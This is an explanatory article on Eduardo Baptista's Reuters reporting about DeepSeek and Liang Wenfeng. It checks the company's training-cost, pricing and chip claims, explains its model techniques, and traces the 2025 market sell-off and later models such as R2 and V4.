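# Eduardo Baptista's Reuters reporting on DeepSeek and Liang Wenfeng

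## Who is Eduardo Baptista, and what has Reuters published on DeepSeek under that byline?

Eduardo Baptista is a Reuters journalist who has covered Chinese technology, science and politics, mostly from Beijing. In late January 2025, Baptista wrote the agency's explainer on DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial-intelligence company whose cheap and capable models had just set off a fall in technology shares. Baptista's byline has since appeared on at least nine more stories about the company and its rivals.

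DeepSeek is only part of Baptista's beat. The Japan Times lists twenty of Baptista's stories from October 2023 to October 2025, and three are plainly about DeepSeek or its competitors. Four are about space, including a Chinese landing on the far side of the moon and satellite rivals to Elon Musk's Starlink. Others cover North Korean defectors, false eyelashes that North Korea exports through China, trade diplomacy, and an essay by the basketball player LeBron James in a Chinese state newspaper. A January 2024 story, directly relevant to the later DeepSeek reporting, traced how China's military and government were still acquiring banned chips from the American company Nvidia.

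Baptista's earlier career is less well documented. An undated online portfolio, under the fuller name Eduardo Park Monteiro Baptista, begins "Portuguese-Korean journalist and writer" and mentions Hong Kong, Beijing, Seoul and La Paz. It lists bylines in The Economist, CNN, the South China Morning Post, Nikkei Asian Review, Foreign Policy and several other outlets, but some or all of these could be from freelance work rather than staff jobs. The samples are mostly features, including one on the slow automation of Hong Kong's port and one on ethnic Koreans from China who work in South Korea. The list doesn't include Reuters, so the portfolio probably predates Baptista's current job there.

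### The company and the basic terms

DeepSeek builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund that already had a stock of powerful Nvidia chips, according to AFP's *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026). Liang also co-founded the fund, High-Flyer, which trades using mathematical models and paid for DeepSeek's early work. Three DeepSeek models recur in the coverage: V3, a general model released in December 2024; R1, which came out on January 20, 2025 and made the company famous; and V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026.

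Reuters usually calls these models open-source, though "open-weight" is more exact. DeepSeek publishes a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, so anyone can download and run it. Strictly, open source would also include the training data and code.

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* explained in September 2025 that "training cost" normally refers to the expense of running a cluster of chips for weeks or months over vast amounts of text and code. Inference comes afterwards, when the finished model answers users. A company trains a model once but pays for inference with every question, so a low figure for one is weak evidence about the other.

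Companies charge for the use of a model by the token, a word or piece of a word. Mo and Goh (2025) reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance, DeepSeek lead Chinese push in AI reasoning* that R1 cost 16 yuan ($2.20) per million tokens, against 438 yuan for o1, the OpenAI model that DeepSeek said R1 equalled. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are tokens too, so the price of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Adnan Masood of the technology services firm UST told Reuters that R1 often used three times as many tokens as a scaled-down OpenAI model (*DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in*, February 2025).

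American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. They barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in the autumn of 2022 (one of Baptista's stories gives September, another October). Nvidia then designed a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, the H800, which Washington barred in late 2023. *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration approved sales of a newer chip, the H200, in January 2026, but that disagreements over terms in both countries held up shipments. Much of the interest in DeepSeek comes from these rules, because investors and officials wanted to know how a company subject to them had come so close to the leading American AI companies, and whether it had complied.

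### The stories and their sources

Baptista is credited as a reporter on ten of the Reuters stories in the table below and as an editor on one. Some are much easier for a reader to check than others. The first, an explainer titled *What is DeepSeek and why is it disrupting the AI sector?* (Baptista, 2025), is among the easiest, since it draws mainly on Chinese corporate records, posts on the companies' official accounts and a DeepSeek research paper. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), an investigation published in October 2025, draws on a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. *A year on from DeepSeek shock* (Baptista, 2026), an anniversary piece, relies on named analysts and other outlets' reports.

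Other Reuters stories rely on unnamed sources. DZRH News in the Philippines published one as *China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026). Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil published another, the latest with Baptista's byline, as *DeepSeek capta US$ 15 bilhões para ampliar disputa global por IA* (2026).

| Date | Subject | Authors | Kind of sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27–28, 2025 | Explainer on DeepSeek | Baptista | Corporate records, company posts and paper, named critics |
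| January 28, 2025 | Profile of Liang Wenfeng | Baptista | Liang's earlier interviews with Chinese media |
| January 30, 2025 | Alibaba model said to surpass V3 | Baptista, as listed by The Japan Times | Company statement |
| February 25, 2025 | Plans for R2, the successor to R1 | Baptista, as listed by The Japan Times | Former employees and fund professionals, mostly unnamed; documents |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's theoretical profit margin | Baptista | Company statement |
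| September 2025 | Training cost of R1 | Baptista | DeepSeek's paper in the journal Nature |
| October 27, 2025 | Military use of DeepSeek | Baptista and Potkin | Patents, tenders, research papers; a named analyst |
| February 12, 2026 | Chinese AI a year after R1 | Baptista | Named analysts, media reports, company statements |
| April 24, 2026 | Preview of V4 | Baptista, Wang and Pan | Company statements, named analysts and engineers |
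| July 7, 2026 | DeepSeek's own chip | "Reuters staff"; Baptista as one of two editors | Three unnamed people |
| October 22, 2026 | $15 billion funding round | Kane Wu, Yantoultra Ngui and Baptista | Four unnamed people |

The September 2025 story ends with a reporting credit to Baptista alone. The evidence for Baptista's credit on the R2 and Alibaba stories is the author page at The Japan Times, which does not show joint authors, so either story may have had more than one reporter.

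Some other Reuters stories on DeepSeek are easy to mistake for Baptista's. Liam Mo and Brenda Goh wrote the January 2025 report on ByteDance and DeepSeek's reasoning models. They also wrote *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025), about a DeepSeek researcher's rare public appearance. *DeepSeek releases model it calls 'intermediate step' towards 'next-generation architecture'* (2025), a September story on an experimental version of V3, credits only "Beijing Newsroom". Baptista's earliest confirmed story on the company is the January 2025 explainer, published a month after V3 came out. No confirmed Baptista story is mainly about government bans on DeepSeek, though the R2 and V4 stories mention them in passing.

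An unusual credit at the end of the July 2026 chip story lists "Reuters staff" as the reporters and Baptista and Tomasz Janowski as the editors. That one credit is not enough evidence of a promotion or a change of post, and by October Baptista was again among the reporters, on the funding story.

In that funding story, the number of unnamed sources varies by claim. Four people told Reuters that DeepSeek had raised about 100 billion yuan. Two of them said the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among the largest investors, and a single source said there were more than fifteen investors in all. One person also warned that the financial details and the list of investors could still change. The total is therefore better supported than the details. Reuters added that Bloomberg had reported the round first. The company's own statements also call for caution. For example, Reuters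 attributes the claim that V4 beat other open models on tests of world knowledge to DeepSeek itself.

### How wire copy reaches its readers

Reuters is a wire service that sends stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which pay to reprint them. Reuters puts the reporters' names at the top of a story, followed by a dateline with the city, and ends with a credit line for reporting, additional reporting and editing. Clients may cut any of these, write their own headline, or shorten or translate the text.

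Reporters' names are quickly lost when other outlets republish Reuters stories, as happened with the chip story. CNA's *China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026) appeared on July 7 with its author field blank. A day later, DZRH News put its own name at the top and identified the story as Reuters' work only in the last line. The Malaysian newspaper The Sun ran the R2 story without a byline or credits.

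Versions can also differ in substance, since the agency updates a story through the day and each client takes the text at a different moment. The V4 story exists in at least two forms. Reuters' *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips* (2026), dated April 24, has only "By Reuters" at the top, but its closing credits name all three reporters, two further contributors (Liam Mo and Samuel Indyk) and two editors. Nvidia's shares are flat in that version but up in the text that The Jakarta Post published on April 26, after a strong forecast from the chipmaker Intel. A more important difference for judging V4 is that the Jakarta Post text has new material from engineers, one of whom, Daniel Dewhurst, advised caution about DeepSeek's benchmark claims until independent evaluations were available.

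When a news agency finds a mistake, it sends the story out again by the same route, with a note at the top. A "correction" fixes an error of fact, while a "refile" usually fixes an error of form. The Sunday Guardian's copy of Baptista and Potkin's investigation opens with a refile notice about formatting and bullet points. The Indian newspaper adds that the text came through a syndicated feed, that everything except the headline is verbatim and that liability lies with the original publisher. The copy breaks off in the middle of a sentence. A client that took a story before a correction can go on displaying the error for years, so a reprint without a correction notice is weak evidence that Reuters never issued one. The agency's own latest version is the most reliable source for exact wording. Folha's translation is good evidence for names and sums but poor evidence for the phrasing of a quotation.

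### News copy and personal views

None of these stories gives Baptista's opinion on the risks of AI. Reuters news stories attribute judgments to other people, and editors as well as reporters shape the text. Baptista and Potkin mention "growing concern" that a conflict between Beijing and Washington could lead to the unchecked use of AI-powered munitions, without saying they share it. Some sentences do go beyond attribution, such as the R2 story's forecast that the new model was "likely to worry the U.S. government", but that forecast concerns Washington's reaction rather than the reporter's own.

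The subjects Baptista covers are also a poor guide to Baptista's views on AI, because newsroom assignments depend on the day's events and on who is free. The bleakest view of AI in this coverage came from the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli, who told a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over the rest of the work people do within 10 to 20 years. Mo and Goh reported that view, which doesn't mean they share it, and the same caution applies to Baptista's reporting. The portfolio is in Baptista's own words, but it contains a short self-description and samples of earlier journalism, with no comment on AI risk.

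## What did the reports say about DeepSeek's models, their cost and the market shock?

In the January 2025 explainer on DeepSeek's success, Baptista reported that the company had trained V3 with less than $6 million worth of computing power from Nvidia's H800 chips, that it charged 20 to 50 times less for R1 than OpenAI did for o1, and that its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's US store. He took the training figure from a DeepSeek paper and the price comparison from the company's WeChat account, and attributed both to DeepSeek. Other documents support both claims, though the training figure covers only a small part of the cost of developing the model.

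### The $5.6 million training figure

DeepSeek set out the sum in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The unit is the GPU hour, meaning one chip running for one hour. V3 took 2.788 million of them: 2.664 million for the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, 119,000 to lengthen the texts it could handle, and 5,000 for final tuning. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per hour for an H800:

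2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The company used 2,048 chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German report on the figure, points out that the rent is hypothetical. Baptista blurred this in a March 2025 Reuters story, *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, by writing that DeepSeek claimed to have spent less than $6 million "on chips". That would be about $2,700 for each H800, but chips of this class sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so the explainer's wording, "worth of computing power", was the accurate one.

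DeepSeek also said the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a model to see how much it matters.) The sum doesn't include salaries or the purchase of the chips either.

The explainer cited analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, who wrote that V3's total training costs were unknown but much higher than $5.58 million. They were right, but DeepSeek had made much the same qualification a month earlier. The explainer omitted it, so a reader could easily conclude that the analysts had caught the company understating its costs. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an analysis in the newsletter Interconnects, first objected that the "cited numbers" were "not yet true", then added a note that it was criticizing the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been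 explicit about the figure's limits.

### What R1 cost to use

The claim about R1's price is easier to check because DeepSeek and OpenAI both published their rates. The table compares the prices DeepSeek (2025) announced at R1's release with OpenAI's list prices for o1 at the time. Cached input is text the system has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

| Price per million tokens | R1 | o1 | o1 ÷ R1 |
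|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.14 | $7.50 | 54 |
| New input | $0.55 | $15.00 | 27 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | 27 |

The ratios run from 27 to 54, close to DeepSeek's "20 to 50". Bernstein's own estimate in February was 20 to 40 times.

These prices are per token, though, and in Adnan Masood's tests R1 often needed three times as many tokens as o3-mini, a scaled-down model that OpenAI released less than two weeks after R1. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini. If R1 needed three times the tokens, work that cost $4.40 with o3-mini would have cost $6.57 with R1, about 50% more. R1 was cheaper than o1, but for some tasks OpenAI had a competitive alternative almost immediately.

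A low price could also mean that DeepSeek was selling at a loss. The company addressed this on March 1, 2025 in a technical post, DeepSeek's *Day 6*, which was the basis for Baptista's story on the 545% ratio. Over 24 hours, DeepSeek had used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, to answer users of V3 and R1. At the same assumed rent of $2 an hour, the cost was:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

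In that time the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's prices, the cached input would have earned about $48,000, the new input $146,000 and the output $368,000. DeepSeek put the total at $562,027. Subtracting the cost would leave a profit of $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Companies normally state profit margin as a share of revenue, and DeepSeek's would be about 85% on that basis.

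The income DeepSeek called theoretical assumed that every token was billed at R1's rate, although V3 was much cheaper, the website and app were free, and developers got a discount at night. Baptista reported all three caveats and DeepSeek's statement that its actual revenue was "substantially lower". The cost figure also excluded training, research and staff. A column that month, Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025), praised the transparency but stressed that the profits were only potential.

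The post is still decent evidence that the models were cheap to run. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside open-source team later ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100 chips and nearly matched the speed that DeepSeek had reported. The team put its cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. So DeepSeek probably didn't need to subsidise its paid service.

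### Where the savings come from

Reuters' February 2025 exclusive on R2 named two techniques behind DeepSeek's low costs, mixture-of-experts and multi-head latent attention, but its one-line explanation of each is misleading.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks called experts, and a component called a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert handles every token, and the layer adds up the results. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or about 5.5%, for each token.

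Reuters wrote that the technique divides a model into "different areas of expertise" and activates only those "related to a query". Nobody assigns the experts subjects, although this wording suggests that a law question would go to a law expert. The experts are typically identical in structure, according to *LIMINAL* (2025), a technical paper on the speed of language models, and the router learns in training which ones to use. They do come to specialise in different types of input, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains. The router also makes a new choice for each token in each layer, so a single answer can draw on a large share of the model.

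Mixture-of-experts has a large effect on training costs. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many GPU hours as V3. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Training compute grows roughly with active parameters multiplied by tokens, so mixture-of-experts could account for most of the gap by itself, although the two companies' chips and methods also differed.

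When the model is in use, the saving depends on scale. The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters, and different tokens use different experts. The German company Aleph Alpha calculated in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) that a server handling many requests at once may have to load nearly the whole model, and that such a model needs many more users than a dense one to reach the same economies of scale. DeepSeek had enough users, and it spread the experts over 144 chips at a time when generating answers, so that each chip held only a few. Someone who downloads the model for private use won't get costs nearly as low as DeepSeek's.

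DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. For each earlier token, a model uses two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value". Models store these lists in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them, but the cache becomes a bottleneck in long texts, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek's method compresses each token's key and value into one shorter list, stores only that list, and expands it when needed. TechNode's *DeepSeek reveals cost cutting methods for V3 large model training* (2025) reports that this cut the cache to 70 kilobytes per token, as little as a seventh of what competing models use. DeepSeek's March post gives an average of 4,989 tokens in the cache, which would take up about 0.35 gigabytes per conversation. A cache seven times that size would take up about 2.4 gigabytes, and each chip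 could serve far fewer people at once.

Reuters explained this technique as letting a model "process different aspects of one piece of information simultaneously". That fairly describes ordinary multi-head attention, which language models had used for years, but it leaves out the compression, which is new and produces the saving.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The exclusive didn't explain the method that turned V3's base model into a reasoning model, which was reinforcement learning: training by trial and reward. DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format, and scored it. The training compared each score with the rest of its group:

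advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, but limits how far the model can change in one step. The older standard method usually trains a second model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. Using the group average instead avoids the computation that second model requires.

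DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero how to reason, but during training the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base model and trained it on thousands of readable worked examples, then on about 800,000 further samples, with a round of reinforcement learning after each.

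The explainer reported DeepSeek's claim that its models were on a par with the best from OpenAI and Meta. The company's own results for R1 support this in mathematics and competitive programming but less well elsewhere. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics test, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. But o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. The claim also had some outside support from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one of the site's rankings.

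### The $294,000 figure

DeepSeek first gave a training cost for R1 in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. Baptista covered it in a story that one Reuters client ran under the headline *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025). That headline is wrong if "reported" refers to the earlier $5.6 million, because the two figures cover different work and have to be added together.

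The $294,000 covers turning the existing V3 base model into R1. DeepSeek again assumed $2 per GPU hour and split the total into $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made clear that this total excludes the base model. With the base model included, the computing comes to about $5.9 million. The breakdown also leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100 chips.

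Reuters' story mentioned those experiments but not the cost of V3. It also placed the $294,000 figure near a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman's figure is fairly compared with V3's $5.6 million, which is still far lower.

The story also leaves a smaller gap in the cost. It reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which comes to only $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. More than two-thirds of the total cost came from R1-Zero, which ran for 198 hours on the same number of chips.

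### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and couldn't disclose them because of US export controls. Baptista's explainer reported that Wang made the claim "without providing evidence" and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded. By a month later, Reuters had asked Wang for proof and received none.

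*DeepSeek Debates*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but distinguished these from 50,000 H100s. Hopper also includes the H800 and the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis put the number of H100s at about 10,000 and the number of H800s at about the same. These figures are also estimates, but they are more specific than Wang's claim and show how it could have arisen from a confusion of product names.

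DeepSeek's own documents establish only a minimum for how many chips it has. Its March 2025 post shows up to 278 servers, containing 2,224 H800s, answering users at once, and in the September paper it acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the controls began. Nvidia disputed this, saying the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. No public evidence has confirmed Wang's figure of 50,000.

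The $5.6 million figure is based on the hours V3's training took, so owning more chips wouldn't change it. A large stock of chips would, however, support Bernstein's point about the total cost.

### The sell-off of January 27, 2025

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on Monday, January 27, wiping out roughly $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Reuters later put the wider fall in global equities at more than $1 trillion.

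American technology companies had pledged billions of dollars for AI, much of it for Nvidia's best chips. Investors reasoned that much of that spending might be unnecessary if a Chinese company could match American models for under $6 million on weaker chips. Baptista gave this account of the fall in the January explainer and again in a March story, which called DeepSeek's cost claim a partial cause.

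The reasoning had a weak point because the $5.6 million was the cost of one training run, while the pledges were for whole fleets of data centres, which also serve users. Reuters' February exclusive made a similar mistake when it described R1 as competitive with models developed "at the costs of hundreds of billions of dollars", though no single model had cost anything like that. The timing is also odd, because DeepSeek had published the V3 figure a month before the crash. The app's rise to the top of Apple's chart probably did more than any new fact about costs to bring the figure to investors' attention.

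Others argued at the time that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. For example, if the price of an AI answer falls by 90% and people ask for twenty times as many, total spending doubles.

Events have so far supported that side. By late February, Reuters reported that Western and Chinese technology giants planned to keep spending heavily, although OpenAI had cut prices and Google had introduced cheaper tiers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all increased their capital spending in 2025 and planned further increases for 2026. Nvidia, worth about $3.5 trillion before the crash, passed $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion that October. Investors who sold because they expected spending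 to collapse were wrong, but this doesn't prove that cheaper models caused the growth, since reasoning models and AI agents also use far more computing per task.

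## What did the reports reveal about Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer and the next model?

Reuters published Baptista's profile of Liang Wenfeng on January 28, 2025, the day after the sell-off. The profile covered Liang's attendance at a symposium held that month by China's premier, Li Qiang, his choice of research over consumer apps, his case for open models and his aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a separate story about High-Flyer, Baptista explained that OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable tasks better than people. Liang had not spoken to the press for six months. His views in the profile came from two interviews with Waves, a Chinese business outlet, in May 2023 and July 2024.

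### What Liang told Waves

Reporters had little to use besides the two interviews. The Pekingnology newsletter post *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* pointed readers to English translations of both, called them "certainly not enough", and added an older conversation with the fund's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe.

In the 2024 interview, Liang said DeepSeek chose research over apps because he thought AI was in a period of technical innovation rather than applications. He expected the industry to specialise, with DeepSeek supplying the underlying models and other companies building products on them, but he didn't rule out apps if DeepSeek ever needed them. He said AGI might take two, five or ten years, and that DeepSeek was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and code, models that handle images and other media as well as text, and language itself.

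Liang's case for open models was partly commercial. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, so a company's lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing its work and earned respect that helped with recruitment. He promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models as OpenAI had. It has kept that promise so far, since anyone can download its V4 models.

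Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times the computing power of the world leaders, with weaker model designs and training methods doubling the requirement and less efficient use of data doubling it again. He nonetheless said China was short of confidence and of ways to organise talented people, rather than of capital.

The Waves interviews are good evidence of Liang's stated aims but weaker evidence of how the company works, because he was describing his own firm. Accounts of his early life also differ slightly. Reuters later wrote that Liang was born in 1985 in a rural village in Guangdong province, while he told Waves that he grew up in a "fifth-tier city" there, where his father taught at a primary school. Both could be true, since Chinese cities often administer the villages around them.

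### When DeepSeek began

Baptista's explainer and profile, published within about a day of each other, give different dates for High-Flyer's announcement of its AGI research group. The explainer gives March 2023, and the profile gives April, which is correct. Yicai Global's *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*, dated April 17, 2023, reports that the fund released its statement on April 14. Reuters had also given April in a 2023 story, *Chinese quants redouble AI bets amid ChatGPT frenzy*.

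According to Yicai, the announcement set off rumours that High-Flyer wanted AGI for trading shares. Lu denied them on social media, writing that AGI was "much more useful and valuable" than that. This detail would have been useful in the 2025 coverage.

The explainer and the profile also differ on when DeepSeek was created. The research group became a separate company on July 17, 2023, three months after the announcement. A reporter could reasonably treat either event as the start. Reuters later published a correction to the profile.

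### Inside DeepSeek and High-Flyer

The February 25, 2025 exclusive relied much less on Liang's own account. Reuters interviewed a dozen former employees, along with people in the quantitative-fund industry who knew DeepSeek and High-Flyer, and reviewed state media articles, company posts and research papers going back to 2019.

The former employees described a company run more like a research laboratory than a business. Two of them said they usually worked eight-hour days, while China's technology giants are known for "996", or 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Interns and recent graduates made up most of the staff, and Liang worked alongside them on technical details. Benjamin Liu, a 26-year-old researcher who had left the previous September, said Liang "gave us control and treated us as experts". This fits what Liang had told Waves, that DeepSeek didn't assign fixed roles and that anyone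 with an idea could use the training chips without approval. However, Reuters quoted no current employee, and conditions may have changed once the company became famous.

Three people told Reuters that DeepSeek and High-Flyer paid generously. According to a rival fund manager who knew Liang, a senior data scientist at High-Flyer could earn 1.5 million yuan a year (about $200,000), while competitors rarely paid more than 800,000. Reuters gave no figures for DeepSeek, whose salaries could be quite different.

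High-Flyer could afford this because it had been one of China's most successful funds. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that it was the first Chinese quantitative fund to raise more than 100 billion yuan, though its assets had fallen since 2021 to around $8 billion. An executive said in 2020 that the fund was reinvesting 70% of its revenue, mostly in AI research.

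Reuters reported that High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021. IBM's explainer *DeepSeek* gives consistent figures, putting the fund's first investment at $28 million in 2019 and its 2021 investment at five times that amount. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, these are about 200 million and 1 billion yuan. The two accounts differ by a year on when the spending began, and both may come from the company's own statements.

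The larger cluster, Fire-Flyer II, had around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Reuters, and was already running when Washington barred their export in 2022. But one count for 2022 gives the cluster 5,000 A100s, in 625 servers of eight chips each. The Korea Times (2025) reports that by May 2023 Liang was saying the company had accumulated more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, but he didn't elaborate. High-Flyer clearly bought thousands of A100s before the ban, but it is less certain that it had 10,000 by then.

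The purchases worried China's securities regulators, who wondered why a hedge fund needed so many chips and what it might do to the market with them. They decided not to intervene, a decision Reuters called crucial for DeepSeek. This account came from one person with direct knowledge of officials' thinking. The description fits DeepSeek's early research, since former employees said the A100s helped attract talented researchers and allowed large experiments, but DeepSeek trained V3 on the later H800s.

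Another single source told Reuters that Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, because officials feared that hype would draw unnecessary attention. Liang's silence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since he gave very few interviews even before DeepSeek became famous.

### What happened to R2

The exclusive led with the news that DeepSeek was speeding up the launch of R2, the successor to R1, according to three people familiar with the company. Two of them said it had planned to release R2 in early May 2025 and now wanted it out as early as possible. DeepSeek hoped R2 would write better code and reason in languages other than English.

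DeepSeek had not released R2 by the end of May. The table shows the main models it released instead, and Willison's *34 posts tagged “deepseek”* (2026) records most of them.

| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | V3-0324 | Stronger at coding; standard MIT open-source licence |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Deeper reasoning, fewer invented facts, better coding |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | One model that can answer directly or reason first |
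| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Cheaper processing of long texts |
| December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | New flagship, and a variant with gold-medal results on the year's International Mathematical Olympiad |
| April 2026 | V4 preview | New generation in two sizes, Pro and Flash |

R1-0528 came only a few weeks after the planned date for R2 and brought some of the improvements that Reuters had described. DeepSeek said its performance was approaching that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1-0528 may have begun as R2, but no public evidence shows this. V3.1 then removed much of the reason for a separate R series. According to DeepSeek, V3.1's reasoning mode matched the quality of R1-0528, responded faster, and used 25% to 50% fewer tokens for the same scores in the company's benchmarks.

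Two other news organisations, both citing unnamed people, offered explanations for the delay. The Information reported in June 2025 that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. The Huawei explanation is plausible, because a year later Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with the far more complex work of training.

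No model named R2 has appeared, and DeepSeek's newest releases all carry V4 names. The exclusive was therefore a poor forecast, but that doesn't make it false. Reuters described what DeepSeek intended in February, and later stories about a troubled R2 suggest that the project existed. The claim that DeepSeek was hurrying is harder to judge, because outsiders couldn't distinguish an attempt to hurry from a failed training run. "Rushes to launch" in the headline was the least certain part of the story and a weak basis for expecting a model within weeks.

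### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek previewed V4 on April 24, 2026. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, gives the sizes as 1.6 trillion parameters for Pro and 284 billion for the cheaper Flash. Muller also quotes a company statement about a context, the text a model can consider at once, of "one million words". Baptista and colleagues gave the length in tokens, which is more accurate. A million tokens is less text than a million words because many words take more than one token. Reuters reported that V4's context was on a par with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and needed a fraction of the computing power.

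Baptista and colleagues gave most prominence to the chips. DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend processors, and Huawei said the model could run across its full line of Ascend systems. Huawei also said its chips were used in "some of" the training. Reuters' July story on DeepSeek's own chip, as published by DZRH News, specified that this meant part of the training of Flash, the smaller model. These reports did not establish that DeepSeek no longer needed Nvidia, whose chips probably did much of the rest of the training.

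The story also reported that DeepSeek's lead within China had "evaporated" as domestic rivals released competitive models. V4 still led investors to sell shares in two of those rivals, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which both fell 9%. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said V4 had reached the top of the site's trending list faster than any earlier model. He also noted that V4 couldn't handle images or video, so DeepSeek's main model still lacked one of Liang's three bets from 2024.

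Daniel Dewhurst sensibly advised waiting for independent tests before trusting the benchmarks, and some tests are now available. DeepSeek released an updated Flash on July 31, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it 50 on its general index, at a cost of about $0.03 per task. Several models scored higher, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but they cost between $0.40 and $3 per task. Willison thought the new Flash might be the best value available. It cost $0.27 per million output tokens, about an eighth of R1's launch price. These results support DeepSeek's reputation for cheap models and the report that it had lost its clear lead. They don't test the company's claim about Pro's world knowledge, which involved a different model and a different kind of benchmark.

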